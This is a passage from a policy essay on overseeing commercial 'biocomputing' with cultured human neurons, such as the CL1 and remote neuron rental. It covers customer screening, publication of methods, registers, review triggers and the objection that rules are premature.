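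| October 2022 | DishBrain paper | |
| February 2023 | | Baltimore Declaration |
| March 2024 | | Nuffield Council's first briefing |
| May 2024 | FinalSpark describes its rental service | |
| November 2024 | | Asia Pacific group meets in Singapore |
| March 2025 | CL1 goes on sale | |
| April 2025 | | China's organoid guidelines |
| November 2025 | | *Science* paper and Asilomar meeting |
| February 2026 | Doom demonstration | |
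| March 2026 | Data centres announced in Melbourne and Singapore | |
| April 2026 | | Asia Pacific recommendations |
| May 2026 | | Nuffield Council's full report |
| August 2026 | First Singapore rack demonstrated | |
| September 2026 | | Asilomar report |
| October 2026 | | UK alliance formed |

Advisers had written two major documents on organoids before the DishBrain paper, and the Asia Pacific group met four months before the CL1 went on sale. But nothing in the right-hand column is a statute, and most of it does not discuss commercial computing in detail. The British alliance formed 19 months after the CL1 went on sale and has not yet written its guidance.

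The next steps will take longer. The organisers of the Asilomar process propose two to three years to produce a working draft of guidelines and a way to monitor the field. If a culture lives for six months, a provider will replace it four to six times in that period. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), a shorter account of the same meeting, calls for five to ten years of committed funding. In October, the foundation's president wrote in *From Principles to Practice* (Montojo, 2026) that its next step is to help "catalyze" a collaborative effort, which is a smaller commitment than creating a body with staff and a budget.

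### Screening customers who never see the cells

No law appears to require anyone to check customers' stimulation programs, although Cortical Labs may check some of them itself. A university customer might have to consult its own ethics committee, but a committee set up for human subjects or animals could reasonably reply that the project involves neither.

Companies that make DNA to order offer a possible model. Before shipping, many of them check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. A company that sells neurons could check identities just as easily, but it couldn't screen patterns of stimulation in the same way, because there is no list of harmful ones and nobody knows whether any pattern makes a culture suffer.

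A provider could still monitor how much stimulation of a given kind each culture receives. In a Dresden session with 490 wrong answers, four seconds of noise at 5 Hz after each one would add up to:

490 × 4 × 5 = 9,800 pulse times

The best session, with 44 wrong answers, would have had 880 pulses. The software already records these pulses, so a provider could flag the first session automatically without reading the customer's code or knowing the task. It could then ask the customer to fix the program before continuing.

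Any threshold would be arbitrary at first, and flagging a session does not imply that the culture suffered. But flagging creates a record, so if someone later finds good evidence that unpredictable stimulation is bad for a certain kind of tissue, the company will know which cultures received it and which customers to contact.

Rules are harder to enforce when the neurons are in another country. The Nuffield group wants British tissue banks to refuse overseas projects that would break British law or accepted ethical standards. At present this would stop few computing projects, because British law allows them and the alliance has not yet written the standards. And it would apply only to tissue that leaves the country, so it would not cover a British customer who remotely rents neurons in Melbourne. The group also proposes that British institutions log every project involving the "use" of organoids,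 which could cover remote users too if the guidance makes clear that renting counts.

### Should the methods be public?

Some published methods could make cultures more brain-like, for example by adding blood vessels, a working brainstem or a reward system. Once a method is public, a laboratory without ethicists or oversight can follow it. People who worry about sentience might therefore want journals to treat such methods the way biologists treat dangerous research on viruses.

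The comparison is weak in one respect, because a dangerous virus can spread and kill people who had no part in the experiment, whereas the potential victim here is the culture itself, which takes months of skilled work to grow. Separately, organoids could help someone develop weapons that attack the nervous system, and participants at Asilomar wanted existing policies on dual-use research to cover this risk. None of them advocated banning the study of pathogens in organoids.

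Secrecy would also do more harm in this field than in most, because outsiders cannot judge whether a product might be sentient unless they know which cells it contains and how those cells connect. If journals withheld methods, only the companies would have that information, and independent critics could not check their products. Patent law already encourages disclosure, because inventors have to describe how their inventions work in exchange for protection.

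A better approach is to publish the methods and attach conditions. The Asilomar participants suggested that journals require authors to certify that their work has had proper ethics review, and that editors refuse papers that raise serious concerns without justification. Editors could also ask authors to report any structure that bears on sentience, such as a brainstem, alongside the methods. For the few methods that would make tissue a realistic candidate for sentience, journals could reasonably delay publishing the detailed protocol until after a review.

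Journal policies can have little effect on a company that does not need to publish in journals. They would not have affected the Doom video or its published code.

### Four workable measures

A register is the least demanding option. One working group at Asilomar complained that "there is no central repository" and that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is under way. The Nuffield group wants research institutions, including commercial ones, to log every organoid project and update the entry when plans change. It also wants biobanks, funders and regulators to discuss a central record. For a commercial culture, a useful entry would give the cell types, the number of interconnected neurons, the age of the tissue, any body or machine it controls, and how many hours it has been stimulated. Most providers must already know these things to run their machines.

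A register alone doesn't protect the neurons, so regulators must also decide which entries should lead to a review. Neuron count is easy to measure but is a poor criterion. The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* reports Greely's estimate that the largest neural organoids have one or two million neurons. A threshold of one million would require committee review for some of these medical models but exempt a CL1 with 800,000 neurons, however long customers stimulated it. A threshold of 100,000 would cover nearly everything. A company could also stay below any limit by dividing its neurons between chips, unless the rule counted all the neurons that exchange signals.

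Triggers based on structure and function are harder to write but more relevant to sentience. Asilomar participants suggested watching for sustained oscillations, adaptive responses to stimuli and signs that tissue represents its own internal state, and comparing organoids with simple animals that seem sentient. Some of these criteria are too easy to meet, since DishBrain's flat cultures already responded adaptively. It would be more selective to require a combination of features, such as a working brainstem or its equivalent, or several brain regions joined in a loop that controls a body. The Nuffield group has asked the UK alliance to identify features and experimental steps that may indicate developing sentience, so a British list may follow.

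A use policy is the quickest measure because a provider can write one within a month. It could limit random stimulation, forbid customers from trying to cause distress, and let staff suspend a program. Customers would have to accept it as a condition of renting. Its weakness is that the company writes and interprets the policy itself, and loses money when it enforces it. Publishing the policy and the number of suspensions each year would help outsiders judge whether the company enforces it.

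Independent review would deal with that conflict of interest. The committees in the Nature proposal could provide it, and one Asilomar group suggested a standing consultation service to advise local committees on difficult cases. But advice is not enough if a company can decline it. Universities and funders could give a committee some power by renting only from providers that accept its decisions. This would work while researchers are the main customers, but less well if the companies find the commercial market they hope for.

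### Are these measures premature?

The advisory bodies mostly agree with those who say rules are premature. Present cultures probably feel nothing, and a law written now could lock in the wrong definitions for decades. Ishida and colleagues warn that over-regulation may prohibit or discourage research that harms nobody. Patient advocates at Asilomar said they did not want research to slow down, and participants said one way oversight could fail was by being "too bureaucratic, onerous, or too broad."

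This is a strong objection to a licensing law or a moratorium like Metzinger's. It is also a fair objection to requiring committee review of every flat culture, which would take time and almost certainly protect nothing.

The argument that rules are premature is much weaker when applied to a register. The Nuffield group's case for waiting depends on reviewing the decision as the science changes, and the group itself says that poor records make this difficult. Anyone who thinks legislation is premature needs a way to tell when it no longer is. A use policy is also hard to call premature, because customers are already running programs and a company can revise its terms whenever the evidence changes.

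The objection has some force against triggers, because nobody can yet say exactly which features matter. But a trigger only prompts a review, not a ban. If the list is wrong, a committee will either spend a little time on tissue that feels nothing or miss a case it would also have missed without a list. It also helps to write the list before anyone builds the tissue, because no company yet has a product to lose.

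Even good national rules may only lead companies to move abroad. Ishida and colleagues warn that differences between countries' rules encourage people to choose permissive countries, and remote access makes this unusually easy because customers don't have to move when the cells do. Cortical Labs already has machines in two countries. A provider would have less reason to leave if the rules cost little to follow and customers' universities applied them wherever the cells were.
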